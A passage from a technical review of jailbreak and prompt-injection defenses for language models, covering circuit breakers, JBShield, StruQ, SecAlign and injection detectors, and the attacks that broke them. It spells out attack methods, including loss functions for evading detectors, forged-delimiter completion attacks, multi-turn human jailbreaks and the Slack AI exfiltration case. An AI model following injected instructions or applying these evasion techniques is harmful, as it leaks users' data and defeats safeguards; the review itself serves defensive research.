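The prefilling result best illustrates the strength of circuit breakers. In this attack, as in the one on Claude 3 Opus, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. Circuit breakers can still act after that because they respond to the content of the answer as the model generates it.

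Circuit breakers appeared to reduce the models' usefulness only slightly. Scores on a conversation test fell by less than 1 percent. On 500 harmless requests from real users, the refusal rate rose from 2.0 to 3.4 percent for Mistral and from 2.2 to 6.2 percent for Llama-3. R2D2 refused 10.6 percent of the same requests.

Zou and colleagues extended the method to images and to agents. When attacked with adversarial images, a multimodal model complied with 91.0 percent of harmful prompts without circuit breakers and 14.3 percent with them. When the attacker forced an agent to begin its reply with a tool call, circuit breakers reduced compliance from 82 to 14 percent. They also built Cygnet, a version of Llama-3 that combined circuit breakers with other controls on internal states. Cygnet's attack success rate was zero in every test except the input embedding attack, where it was 7.9 percent.

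These tests were harder than a static attack set because some of the attacks used the protected model's own gradients or hidden states. But GCG and the embedding attack still optimized for their usual target, a reply that opens agreeably, and neither objective included a term for avoiding the circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues also limited their claim to single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message and gets one reply.

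In one of their own experiments, they trained a separate model on each of six categories of harm and tested every model on all six. Protection depended largely on how close the tested category was to the training data, and training on cybercrime alone carried over to other categories less well than training on a broader category did. Defenders therefore still have to anticipate which kinds of harm to train against, even if they don't have to anticipate the attack method.

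### A better attack on the input embeddings

Before the first layer, a model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. GCG can only use real tokens, but an embedding attack changes these numbers directly and can set them to values that match no token. It can therefore follow the gradient in small steps, as attacks on images do.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, thought the reported attack success rates of 15.7 and 9.6 percent were suspiciously low, because in other fields an attack that can change the input without limit should succeed every time. Another warning sign was that the same attack had failed on 8 percent of requests to the undefended Mistral model and 20 percent of those to the undefended Llama-3.

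They made three changes in July 2024, all without tuning any settings:

1. They replaced the optimizer, because the original was very sensitive to the size of its steps. The new one uses only the sign of each gradient value.
2. They started the search from a meaningful instruction instead of a row of the letter x. With the old starting point, the model would give the agreeable opening and then continue with more x's.
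3. They had the model write a reply after every five steps of the search, up to 20 replies per request, and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful.

The first two changes raised the attack success rate from 15.7 to 57.2 percent on Mistral and from 9.6 to 51.7 percent on Llama-3. The third raised it to 100 percent on both, but that increase is not a fair comparison because the third change gave the attacker more chances per request. Still, the original attack had missed most of the successes it could have had without extra chances.

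Schwinn and Geisler used the original judge and checked some of its decisions by hand. Among 20 replies per model, they found one that the judge had wrongly labeled harmful, though other replies to the same request were harmful. Three of 20 replies that the judge had labeled safe were also harmful. The judge therefore probably did not inflate the result.

They also note that the attack matters mainly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because customers of a commercial chatbot send text and can't edit embeddings. The attack also reached 100 percent success on three models without circuit breakers, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, so the weakness isn't unique to models with this defense. The experiment refutes the claim that circuit breakers are robust to embedding attacks, but it doesn't show how well they resist ordinary text attacks.

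### Human attackers over several turns

A month later, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested the defense with ordinary text. The attackers were experienced red teamers, most of whom had tested at least three leading models before release. They used a chat window and saw only the replies, though they could choose among three settings for the randomness of those replies. Up to three people tried each request independently, with 30 minutes each. A jailbreak counted only if human reviewers and GPT-4o all accepted it.

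Li and colleagues chose 240 HarmBench requests and four defenses, all built on Llama-3-8B. Two of the defenses were representation rerouting and Cygnet. The other two were latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains a model against disturbances to its internal states, and DeRTa, which trains it to switch to a refusal partway through a harmful answer. For comparison, they also ran six automated attacks, including GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, with HarmBench's default settings. In the second column, a request counts as broken if any of the six succeeded.

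| Defense | Best single automated attack | Any of six automated attacks | Human attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0%, from Zou and colleagues | 0%, from Zou and colleagues | 70.4% |

The study's abstract reports a human success rate above 70 percent, which is true of three defenses but not of representation rerouting. Successful attacks took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defense. About 92 percent of the successful conversations needed more than one turn.

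Cygnet had also resisted automated attacks better than plain representation rerouting in Zou's tests, but human attackers broke Cygnet more often. The 70.4 percent figure counts only jailbreaks that worked before Cygnet's circuit breaker triggered. Cygnet's public chat page ended the conversation once the breaker triggered, but its API did not. Including jailbreaks by attackers who continued through the API raises the total to 77.5 percent.

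The red teamers' comments help explain the failures. Several noticed that certain words made the model with representation rerouting break down into gibberish, so they agreed with it on substitutes for those words. This suggests that the harmful states the training had disrupted were tied partly to vocabulary. The same sensitivity made the model frustrating to use. One red teamer recalled that a general question about what doctors do could end in gibberish once the answer mentioned disease, and that the conversation could not recover after one such reply. The low refusal rate that Zou's team had measured on everyday requests may not hold for subjects close to the training data.

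Li and colleagues warn against reading the table as a direct comparison of human and automated attacks. The human red teamers had several turns and the automated attacks only one, but GCG could use the model's gradients, which the humans couldn't. A larger limitation is that the red teamers attacked only defended models. Without their success rate on plain Llama-3-8B, we can't tell from the 51.7 percent how much protection the circuit breakers added.

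*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested Llama-3-8B with and without circuit breakers against an automated version of Crescendo, an attack that begins with harmless questions and approaches the forbidden request over several turns. On ten harmful goals, with 20 attacks per goal, 54.2 percent of the attacks on the model with circuit breakers succeeded, only slightly fewer than on the original model. The language models used to score the replies sometimes made errors, so the exact rate is uncertain. But if the comparison is roughly right, circuit breakers added little protection against this attack.

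Li's team also attacked a model treated with RMU, an earlier method that tries to remove hazardous knowledge and on which Zou and colleagues had built. On 43 biosecurity questions, the red teamers' success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined. The red teamers had no expertise in the subject, but they took more time than the automated attacks. The team released its 537 successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts, as a dataset after removing the models' replies and the most sensitive material.

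### The 2025 retest and the protection that remains

In the large retest of October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked circuit breakers with reinforcement learning and succeeded on 100 percent of the HarmBench cases. Unlike the embedding attack, this one used ordinary text, so someone who can only send prompts could also use it, given enough attempts.

Nasr's team attributes the failure to training on a fixed set of attacks. That explanation fits the other defenses in the group better than it fits circuit breakers, which are trained on harmful requests and answers rather than jailbreaks. Their training set is still fixed, though, and the training doesn't search for new ways to get a harmful answer from the current version of the model, as adversarial training searches for new attacks on image models.

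Circuit breakers do better against attacks developed on a different model. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) describes a language model trained to produce many GCG-like suffixes quickly. Its developers optimized it against ordinary Llama-2-7B-Chat, then tried up to 200 suffixes per request on a copy of that model with circuit breakers. The suffixes worked on none of their 100 test requests and on 10 of the 520 in AdvBench, about 2 percent. The developers suspect that the few successful suffixes produced internal states unlike any in the circuit breaker training set.

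The six automated attacks in Li's study together broke representation rerouting on only 8.3 percent of requests, although some of them could run their search on the protected model itself. Circuit breakers thus seem to stop many people who run existing tools unchanged, but they aren't reliable against an attacker who studies the replies and tries again. Some newer attacks also don't rely mainly on the prompt. In *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) hide part of a harmful request in the format specification that developers can send along with a prompt, and they report that this attack still works against circuit breakers.

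### JBShield and its repair

Other defenses read the internal states without retraining the model. Zou and colleagues had also tried this, with a small classifier that stopped the reply when the states looked harmful. On Mistral, the classifier did almost as well as rerouting. The average attack success rate over five tests was 14.3 percent with the classifier and 11.2 percent with rerouting. They cautioned that none of the attackers in those tests knew about the classifier.

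JBShield is a later defense of this type. It measures how strongly a prompt's hidden states point in a "toxic" direction, which separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and in a "jailbreak" direction, which separates jailbreaks from plain harmful requests. It flags a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. A second component then adjusts the hidden states to steer the model toward a safe answer. According to Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, the original JBShield paper reported an attack success rate of 0 percent on Llama-3-8B even against a version of GCG adapted to the defense, but did not describe that version in detail.

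Because JBShield requires both scores to be high, an attacker has to lower only one. Derya and Sunar first tried to weaken the model's refusals without regard to JBShield, which caught nearly all the resulting prompts. Next they lowered JBShield's scores without regard to the refusals. The best version of this attack had an ASR of 50 percent, since many prompts that got past the detector still produced no harmful answer. Their final attack combined the two aims by choosing a suffix *x* to solve

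$$\min_x\; -\cos\big(r,\,h(x)\big)+\cos^2\big(v(x),\,v_{\text{toxic}}\big)$$

In the first term, *h*(*x*) is the hidden state at the last token and *r* is a direction linked to refusal, which points toward harmless prompts in their plots. The second term is the square of JBShield's toxic score, so its gradient fades as the score approaches zero, and the refusal term can then mainly guide the search.

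The search produced a suffix for 88 of 100 requests. Among those 88, the attack succeeded on 53.4 percent against the detector alone and 30.7 percent when the second component was also active. Over all 100 requests, the success rate against the detector alone was about 47 percent. Recalibrating JBShield with different numbers of examples gave rates between 43.6 and 64.1 percent, so the attack's success didn't depend on one choice of thresholds.

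Derya and Sunar then designed a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures alignment with the refusal direction at three layers for each of the last five tokens, which gives 15 numbers per prompt. It compares these with the typical values for harmless prompts and for plain harmful ones, and flags a prompt that is far from both. RTV does not flag plain harmful requests because the model can refuse them itself. With the threshold set to flag about 5 percent of ordinary prompts, RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack that had broken JBShield.

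Derya and Sunar tested RTV against attackers with full knowledge of it, a more direct test than most inventors of defenses had run on their own work. The stronger of two adapted attacks succeeded on 7 percent of requests and took 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield. They attribute this to a conflict between the attacker's aims, since weakening the refusal changes the numbers that have to look normal.

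The printed formula for the adapted attacks casts doubt on that test. The term meant to evade RTV is

$$\frac{\lambda}{d^2+\epsilon}$$

where *d* is the prompt's distance from the harmless group, *λ* is a weight and *ε* a tiny constant. Derya and Sunar write that the term pulls the prompt toward the harmless group. But it shrinks as *d* grows, so a search that minimizes it would push the prompt away and make detection more likely. In a trial of five weights, the smallest worked best, as one would expect if the term was hindering the attack, although a real conflict between the two aims could have the same effect. The mistake may be confined to the printed formula. Derya and Sunar planned to release their code only after peer review, so the 7 percent is weak evidence until someone can check it.

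RTV also missed many attacks that were not designed to evade it. It detected 58 percent of PAIR prompts and 72 percent of AutoDAN prompts. JBShield, which needs examples of each kind of attack in advance, detected 77 and 97 percent. PAIR's prompts are fluent and produce internal states close to those of harmless text. Their fluency had also let them pass the perplexity filters. All the experiments used Llama-3-8B, and none included an embedding attack like the one that had broken circuit breakers.

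## Separating instructions from data with delimiters and fine-tuning

Circuit breakers and JBShield respond to harmful content, so they offer little protection against prompt injections that look harmless. A defense against injections has to get the model to follow instructions in some of the text it reads and treat the rest as data. Some defenses try to do this by marking or repeating parts of the prompt, and others by fine-tuning the model to follow instructions in one part and ignore them in another.

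### One sequence for instructions and data

An application built on a language model usually fills in a template with an instruction, then the data to work on (such as a web page or an email), then a marker for the start of the model's reply. Short strings called delimiters separate these parts. But the model receives them as a single sequence of tokens and processes every token in the same way. It is trained to follow instructions, and nothing in its design limits this to the part that the user wrote.

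*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. It also describes a 2024 attack on Slack AI, the assistant in a workplace messaging service. The attacker posted an instruction in a public channel. When a colleague asked the assistant about something confidential from a private channel, it retrieved both texts and followed the instruction, producing a link that would send the secret to the attacker if the colleague clicked on it.

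The simplest injection adds a new instruction to the data. A slightly stronger one also tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions. A completion attack goes further by imitating the prompt template. It adds a fake answer to the user's request, so that the task looks finished, and then a new instruction between what look like the proper delimiters. Delimiters alone therefore can't separate instructions from data, because an attacker can type them too.

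### Marking the text and repeating the request

The easiest defenses to deploy change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks text by source so that the model can tell the sources apart. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model doesn't follow an injected instruction instead. Other defenses put delimiters around the data, warn the model not to follow instructions inside it, or show the model one example of an injection followed by the correct reply.

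Chen and colleagues tested several of these on two small models, using only handwritten injections. The table gives the attack success rate of whichever injection worked best.

| Defense in the prompt | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 75% |
| Delimiters around the data | 50% | 73% |
| Warning about the data | 35% | 79% |
| Sandwiching | 53–55% | 38% |
| One worked example | 0.5% | 45% |

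The paper gives two slightly different figures for sandwiching, which is why it is shown as a range. On Llama-3, sandwiching reduced the success rate of completion attacks from 47 to 16 percent, but it had no effect on an attack that combined a fake completion with an order to ignore earlier instructions. No defense worked well on both models, even though the attacks were short texts that anyone could copy.

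On the AgentDojo benchmark of tool-using agents, Nasr and colleagues measured attack success rates as low as 1 percent against Spotlighting and sandwiching when they used the benchmark's ready-made attacks. Their search attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both. One of the texts that beat sandwiching presented the attacker's actions as a credential check required before the assistant could carry out the user's request. Repeating the request, as sandwiching does, doesn't help against such a text because following the injection appears to serve the request.

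Without a defense, this search attack always succeeded on two of the three models tested, so defenses that still let it succeed more than 95 percent of the time can have helped very little. On the third model, GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting reduced the success rate from 75 to 47 percent. OpenAI trains its GPT-5 models to prioritize some parts of the input over others, which may make marking the text more effective, but nobody has tested that explanation. Even a 47 percent success rate is a serious risk for an assistant with access to someone's email.

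### StruQ and SecAlign

If a model doesn't already know what delimiters mean, a developer can train it to respect them. StruQ, a 2024 defense from some of the researchers who later developed SecAlign, has three parts:

1. The template uses special tokens, reserved for this purpose, as delimiters.
2. A filter removes those tokens from incoming data, so that an attacker can't forge a delimiter.
3. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model ordinary examples and examples with an extra instruction hidden in the data. In both cases, the correct reply answers only the user's instruction.

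For an input *x* that contains an injection, training minimizes

$$\mathcal L_{\text{StruQ}}=-\log p(y_w\mid x)$$

where *y*_w is the wanted reply. Chen and colleagues argue that this objective is incomplete. A classifier that sorts images into ten classes can hardly raise the probability of the right class without lowering the others. A language model can produce so many different replies that making one of them more likely has little effect on any other, including the reply that the attacker wants.

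SecAlign therefore also trains against *y*_l, the reply to the injected instruction. It uses direct preference optimization, a standard method for teaching a model to prefer one reply over another:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SecAlign}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)\big),\qquad \Delta_k=\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid x)$$

Here π_θ gives the probabilities from the model being trained, and π_ref gives those from a copy made before this training. Δ_w and Δ_l measure how much more likely the training has made the wanted and the unwanted reply. The function *σ* turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* is a constant. The loss falls as the wanted reply becomes more likely and the unwanted reply less likely. On Llama-7B, the average log probability of the unwanted reply fell to about −140 with StruQ and −300 with SecAlign, while the likelihood of the wanted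 reply stayed about the same.

The training set required no human labeling. Chen's team took ordinary examples of instructions and replies and appended the instruction from one example to the data of another. They treated the reply to the original instruction as the wanted output and the reply to the appended instruction as unwanted. Nine-tenths of the injections were plain additions like this, and the rest were completion attacks.

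Chen's team presents SecAlign's training as a form of adversarial training, with nearly the same formula that Mądry's team used for images. But SecAlign uses a fixed recipe for handwritten injections instead of searching for the worst attack, so it never trains on attacks aimed at the current version of the model. The team estimates that running GCG inside the training loop would take thousands of GPU-hours even with its small dataset.

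The main test used 208 cases from AlpacaFarm, a collection of everyday instructions. Each attack added an instruction to print a fixed word and succeeded if the reply began with that word. Chen's team tried handwritten injections, GCG, and AdvPrompter, which trains a language model to write attack suffixes.

| Model | Attack | No defense | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Best handwritten | 51% | 0% | 0% |
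| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GCG | 84% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AdvPrompter | 97% | 45% | 8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Best handwritten | 59% | 2% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | GCG | 89% | 15% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | AdvPrompter | 81% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama-7B | Best handwritten | 75% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Llama-7B | GCG | 97% | 60% | 14% |
| Llama-7B | AdvPrompter | 60% | 4% | 1% |

The StruQ results show that testing a defense with only one optimizer can be misleading. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, StruQ looked nearly secure when tested with GCG alone, but AdvPrompter succeeded in 45 percent of cases.

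SecAlign also resisted static attacks in other settings. In a set of about 9,100 cases, each with its own injected task, it reduced the success rate of a handwritten attack from 64 to 6.5 percent when the injection came at the end of the data. The rate was 11 percent when the injection came at the start, where SecAlign's training had never placed one. On InjecAgent, the success rate fell from 75.9 percent to zero.

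Chen and colleagues acknowledge that SecAlign works only where a template clearly separates instructions from data, and that future attacks may evade it. They don't consider it a complete solution.

### More varied tasks and a stricter test of utility

The low success rates against optimized attacks all came from tests in which the injected instruction was to print a fixed word. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, objected that a defended model might resist this instruction and still follow others. They tested the released StruQ and SecAlign versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on two sets of cases. OpenPromptInjection draws the user's and attacker's tasks from seven types of language problem, such as grammar correction. In MMLU-PI, which they built, both tasks are multiple-choice exam questions.

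Some of these tasks allow partial credit, so Jia's team used an attack success value (ASV) instead of a success rate:

$$\mathrm{ASV}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal U\big(f(p_i\,\|\,z_i\,\|\,q_i),\,r_i\big)$$

In each of the *N* test cases, the model *f* reads the user's prompt *p*ᵢ, the attacker's linking text *z*ᵢ, and the injected prompt *q*ᵢ. The function 𝒰 scores the reply against *r*ᵢ, the correct answer to the attacker's task, which always differs from the correct answer to the user's task. An ASV of 1 means that the model did the attacker's task perfectly every time.

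| Test set | Model | Handwritten attack | GCG | GCG adapted to the delimiters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | No defense | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenPromptInjection | StruQ | 0.03 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| OpenPromptInjection | SecAlign | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| MMLU-PI | No defense | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MMLU-PI | StruQ | 0.10 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| MMLU-PI | SecAlign | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

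The adapted attack exploits the filter in StruQ and SecAlign, which removes reserved tokens from incoming data but leaves similar ones in place. Jia's team used the ordinary tokens with embeddings closest to those of the reserved tokens as fake delimiters. With this change, GCG succeeded as often against StruQ as against the undefended model, while SecAlign still stopped about half of the attacks in OpenPromptInjection. The GCG figures are rough because they come from only 50 cases in OpenPromptInjection and 25 in MMLU-PI.

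Jia and colleagues also conclude from the handwritten attack that the defenses are less effective than their inventors had claimed. This evidence is weaker, especially on MMLU-PI. A model that ignores the injection but answers the user's question wrongly may choose the attacker's answer by chance, and this would count as a successful attack. Both defended models answered only about a third of these questions correctly without an attack, so chance could account for much of an ASV of 0.10 or 0.14.

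In the same study, Jia's team disputes the claim that SecAlign does not harm ordinary work. Chen's team had compared the model's replies, before and after training, with those of davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The SecAlign version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 85.9 percent of these comparisons and the original won 85.4 percent. But a model can get worse and still beat a weak model equally often. Jia's team compared each defended model directly with the original, so a win rate of 50 percent would mean equal quality. SecAlign won 36.4 percent and StruQ won 21.6 percent.

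The defended models also did worse on the benchmark tasks. On OpenPromptInjection, the average score fell from 0.65 to 0.54 with StruQ and 0.48 with SecAlign. On MMLU-PI, it fell from 0.45 to 0.35 with StruQ and 0.34 with SecAlign. Chen's team had measured a much smaller drop, from 65.3 to 63.1 percent, on MMLU, the exam that MMLU-PI draws on. That test used a different version of Llama-3, and the prompt format may also have mattered. Chen's team warns that their models can lose performance unpredictably if the format differs from the one used in training, so developers would have to keep to that exact format.

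Jia's team also tested GPT-4o mini, which has a related defense from OpenAI called the instruction hierarchy. The model is trained to give system instructions priority over the user's, and the user's priority over instructions in data. The handwritten attack had an ASV of 0.68 on OpenPromptInjection and 0.75 on MMLU-PI. Yet Chen's team found that another handwritten attack worked on the same model only 1 percent of the time. Chen's team put the data in a tool's output, the lowest level of the hierarchy, and tested only the instruction to print a fixed word. A developer who puts outside text in a higher-priority part of the prompt may lose much of the protection.

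### Why GCG had failed, and an attack on attention

*May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) examines why GCG did so poorly against SecAlign. The team ran GCG on 50 cases and compared it with a version that picked its shortlist of token swaps at random instead of using gradients. They kept everything else the same, including the starting text and the number of swaps tested.

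Averaged over several runs per case, the random version did just as well, though single runs could differ widely in either direction, depending on the starting text and on luck. The gradients therefore contributed almost nothing, and GCG was searching by trial and error through about 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token suffixes. Pandya and colleagues suspect that GCG's measure of progress, the probability of the attacker's chosen reply, gives the search little useful direction.

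Their attack, ASTRA, first optimizes something else. A language model contains many attention heads, components that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. Each head distributes weights that add up to 1 over the tokens so far. If the injected instruction were the only text in the prompt, the model would follow it, so ASTRA looks for added tokens that draw attention away from everything else. It minimizes

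$$\mathcal L_{\text{att}}=\sum_{l,i}w_{l,i}\Big(1-\sum_{j\in J}A_{l,i}[n,j]\Big)$$

Here *A*_{l,i}[*n*, *j*] is the weight that head *i* in layer *l* gives to token *j* just before the model produces the next token, and *J* contains the positions of the injected instruction. The loss is zero when all the attention counted in the loss falls on that instruction.

The weights *w* are necessary because a model can have more than a thousand heads, most of which hardly affect the outcome. Pandya's team used gradients to estimate how much changing each head's attention would alter the probability of the reply the attacker wants, then dropped the three-quarters of heads with the smallest estimated effect. The last stage of the attack runs ordinary GCG, starting from the text that the attention search found.

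The test again injected the instruction to print a fixed word into 40 AlpacaFarm cases. Chen's team had allowed 20 optimized tokens, all placed after the instruction. Pandya's team also tried adding 5, 10 or 15 tokens before it.

| Optimized tokens | SecAlign Llama-3, GCG | SecAlign Llama-3, ASTRA | SecAlign Mistral, GCG | SecAlign Mistral, ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
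| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

On Mistral, most of the improvement came from the new objective. With the original 20 tokens, ASTRA succeeded in 75 percent of cases, more than twice GCG's rate. On Llama-3, it succeeded in only 20 percent of cases with 20 tokens, and adding five more raised the rate to 57.5 percent. Part of that increase may come from the position of the added tokens, since earlier attacks had none in front of the instruction.

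GCG also improved with more tokens, reaching a 70 percent success rate on Mistral with 35. The 20-token limit was chosen for the test and doesn't constrain real attackers. Chen's threat model allowed injections of any length, and nobody is likely to notice 15 extra tokens in a long web page. Pandya and colleagues propose that evaluators report how the success rate rises with the attacker's budget instead of a single figure.

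StruQ was easier to break. Ordinary GCG with 20 tokens succeeded in 28 of the 40 cases on Mistral and 23 on Llama-3. ASTRA then broke 10 of the remaining 12 on Mistral and 8 of the remaining 17 on Llama-3.

ASTRA requires the model's parameters and the full prompt, including the user's instruction. Pandya and colleagues concede that knowing the full prompt is often unrealistic, but Chen's team had given its attackers the same knowledge, so the result refutes the original claim under the assumptions Chen's team used. Pandya's team consulted the StruQ and SecAlign developers, who supplied the defended models and commented on the work.

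### Starting from an easier version of the model

GCG depends on its starting text, so choosing a better one is another possible way to improve the attack. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, leaving GCG itself unchanged. Fine-tuning changes a model in many small steps, and developers can save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. The first checkpoint is the undefended model, which GCG breaks easily. Yang's team used the suffix that worked there to start an attack on a slightly later checkpoint, repaired it with a few more steps of GCG, and repeated this up to the finished model. About a hundred checkpoints were enough when the team chose those at which the model was changing most.

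Yang's team trained its own StruQ and SecAlign models with the published code and tested each on 50 AlpacaFarm cases. The table compares the checkpoint attack with ordinary GCG run for the same total number of steps.

| Defended model | GCG, same number of steps | Checkpoint attack |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ, Llama-3-8B | 50% | 100% |
| StruQ, Mistral-7B | 90% | 100% |
| StruQ, Qwen2-1.5B | 52% | 90% |
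| SecAlign, Llama-3-8B | 12% | 88% |
| SecAlign, Mistral-7B | 22% | 96% |
| SecAlign, Qwen2-1.5B | 32% | 84% |

Both attacks ran for the same number of steps, so the improvement came from working through the checkpoints. In 20 further cases with varied injected instructions, the checkpoint attack succeeded 80 percent of the time against the SecAlign version of Llama-3, compared with 15 percent for ordinary GCG, so the weakness isn't confined to one phrase.

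Yang's team also found that the suffixes from successive checkpoints gradually moved the finished model's attention from the user's request to the injected text, although the attack never measured attention. This finding agrees well with the reasoning behind ASTRA.

Attackers don't normally have a developer's checkpoints, and Yang and colleagues recommend the method mainly as a test for developers to run before release. But anyone who can download both the undefended and defended models could make artificial checkpoints by blending their parameters in different proportions. Yang and colleagues did this for the SecAlign version of Llama-3, and the attack succeeded in 18 of 20 cases.

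### Conflicting figures for GCG

Success rates for ordinary GCG against the same two defenses differ widely across the four studies. All figures below are for the Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct versions.

| Study | Attacker's task | Cases | StruQ, Llama-3 | StruQ, Mistral | SecAlign, Llama-3 | SecAlign, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Fixed word | 208 | 4% | 15% | 0% | 1% |
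| Pandya and colleagues | Fixed word | 40 | 57.5% | 70% | 12.5% | 32.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | Fixed word | 50 | 26% or 42% | 88% | 6% | 18% |
| Jia and colleagues | Seven language tasks | 50 | ASV 0.80 | not tested | ASV 0.24 | not tested |
| Jia and colleagues | Exam questions | 25 | ASV 0.88 | not tested | ASV 0.72 | not tested |

Yang and colleagues found a likely reason for the low figures in the first row. The original code optimized each suffix with one prompt template and tested it with a slightly different one, which would make any defense look stronger. Yang's paper is also inconsistent, giving both 26 and 42 percent for the same test of StruQ on Llama-3.

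The other differences have more ordinary causes. Pandya and colleagues used the original developers' models, while Yang's team retrained them on fewer GPUs. Both samples were small, and GCG's results depend heavily on luck. Jia and colleagues used different tasks and a different score, so their figures aren't comparable with the rest. Pandya's team also quotes a success rate of about 60 percent against StruQ, which matches Chen and colleagues' figure for Llama-7B, an older model.

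In every row, SecAlign resisted GCG better than StruQ did. Training against the unwanted reply therefore seems to have helped, though the protection was weaker than originally reported.

### Meta SecAlign

Chen and several colleagues then worked with Meta to improve the method and apply it to larger and newer models. They released the resulting open models, called Meta SecAlign, in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They describe the larger one as the first commercial-quality open model with a built-in defense against prompt injection, and as more robust than existing industry solutions, especially in agents.

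Yang's team tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, which is based on Llama-3.1, more realistically. The team used the checkpoint attack on its own SecAlign version of Llama-3 to find one suffix that worked on many prompts, then tried it unchanged on Meta's model. The suffix succeeded in 63.9 percent of 198 new cases, without access to Meta's checkpoints or parameters and without earlier attempts on the target. After five steps of GCG on the target, the success rate rose to 78.3 percent. A suffix from ordinary GCG never worked, even after 5,000 steps on the target.

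Suffixes made on Mistral and Qwen models also never worked on Meta SecAlign. Transfer evidently depends on the two models being closely related, but many open models are, since many developers start from the same few models.

Nasr and colleagues did not find Meta SecAlign robust either. Their search attack and human contestants needed no gradients, so Meta SecAlign's weakness is not limited to odd strings of tokens computed from a model's parameters.

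Developers could train models on the discovered attacks, and Yang's team tried this on a small scale. It trained the SecAlign version of Llama-3 further on 30 cases that contained suffixes from the checkpoint attack, then attacked the new model on 20 other cases. The checkpoint attack's success rate fell from 100 to 50 percent. Training on suffixes from ordinary GCG lowered it only to 85 percent, and training on the injected instruction without a suffix to 95 percent. Image classifiers had likewise gained more from training on strong attacks than on weak ones. The experiment used the same injected instruction in training and testing and ran only one round, so it doesn't show whether repeated rounds would produce a robust model or one that resists only this attack.

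Chen and colleagues suspect applications will need several layers of protection. They suggest combining a model like SecAlign with separate detectors and restrictions on the surrounding system, such as fixing an agent's plan before it reads any outside text.

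## Classifiers that detect injected instructions

A developer who can't retrain a model can add a separate detector that blocks outside text that looks like an attack before the model reads it. Perplexity filters flag improbable text, so they miss fluent injections. Developers train newer detectors on labeled examples of attacks and harmless text. Nasr and colleagues retested four of these newer detectors in 2025: Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.

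### Small classifiers trained on known attacks

The first three are fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa, a small open model from Microsoft based on an earlier model called BERT. This type of classifier reads a text and outputs a score instead of a reply. The score is usually the probability that the text is an attack, and the application blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text.

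Protect AI, a security company, trained its detector on 22 public datasets plus injections based on research papers, security competitions and suggestions from users. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* states that the detector handles only English injections and doesn't detect jailbreaks. The sample code cuts off text after 512 tokens, so if a developer copies it without splitting long documents, the rest of each document goes unchecked.

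Meta's PromptGuard 2 comes in two sizes. According to the larger model's card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, Meta trained PromptGuard 2 on public datasets, injections that Meta generated, and attacks that had worked on earlier versions. Meta also changed the training loss to discourage overfitting to the harmless examples, which had caused false positives on unfamiliar text.

The larger change was a narrower definition of an attack. PromptGuard 2 labels a text malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the new instructions are harmful. Version 1 had a label for any text that might make a model follow an unintended instruction, but Meta dropped it as "too broad to be useful".

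In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built a detector that they later renamed PIGuard. They trained it on 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections, and released all the data. GPT-4o mini wrote 435 of the examples in 17 formats, such as emails and CSV files, because existing datasets had few examples of some formats that attackers often use.

Model Armor is a paid Google service that screens prompts and replies. Google hasn't disclosed how its injection detector works. Customers choose one of three confidence thresholds. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, the service checks each text without the conversation history and doesn't decode text in formats such as Base64.

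### Accuracy on the developers' own tests

Protect AI reports that its detector was 99.93 percent accurate on the company's evaluation set. On 20,000 prompts from datasets not used in training, the detector was 95.25 percent accurate. It caught 99.74 percent of the attacks in those prompts, and 91.59 percent of the prompts it flagged were attacks. These figures imply that it flagged about 9 percent of the harmless prompts.

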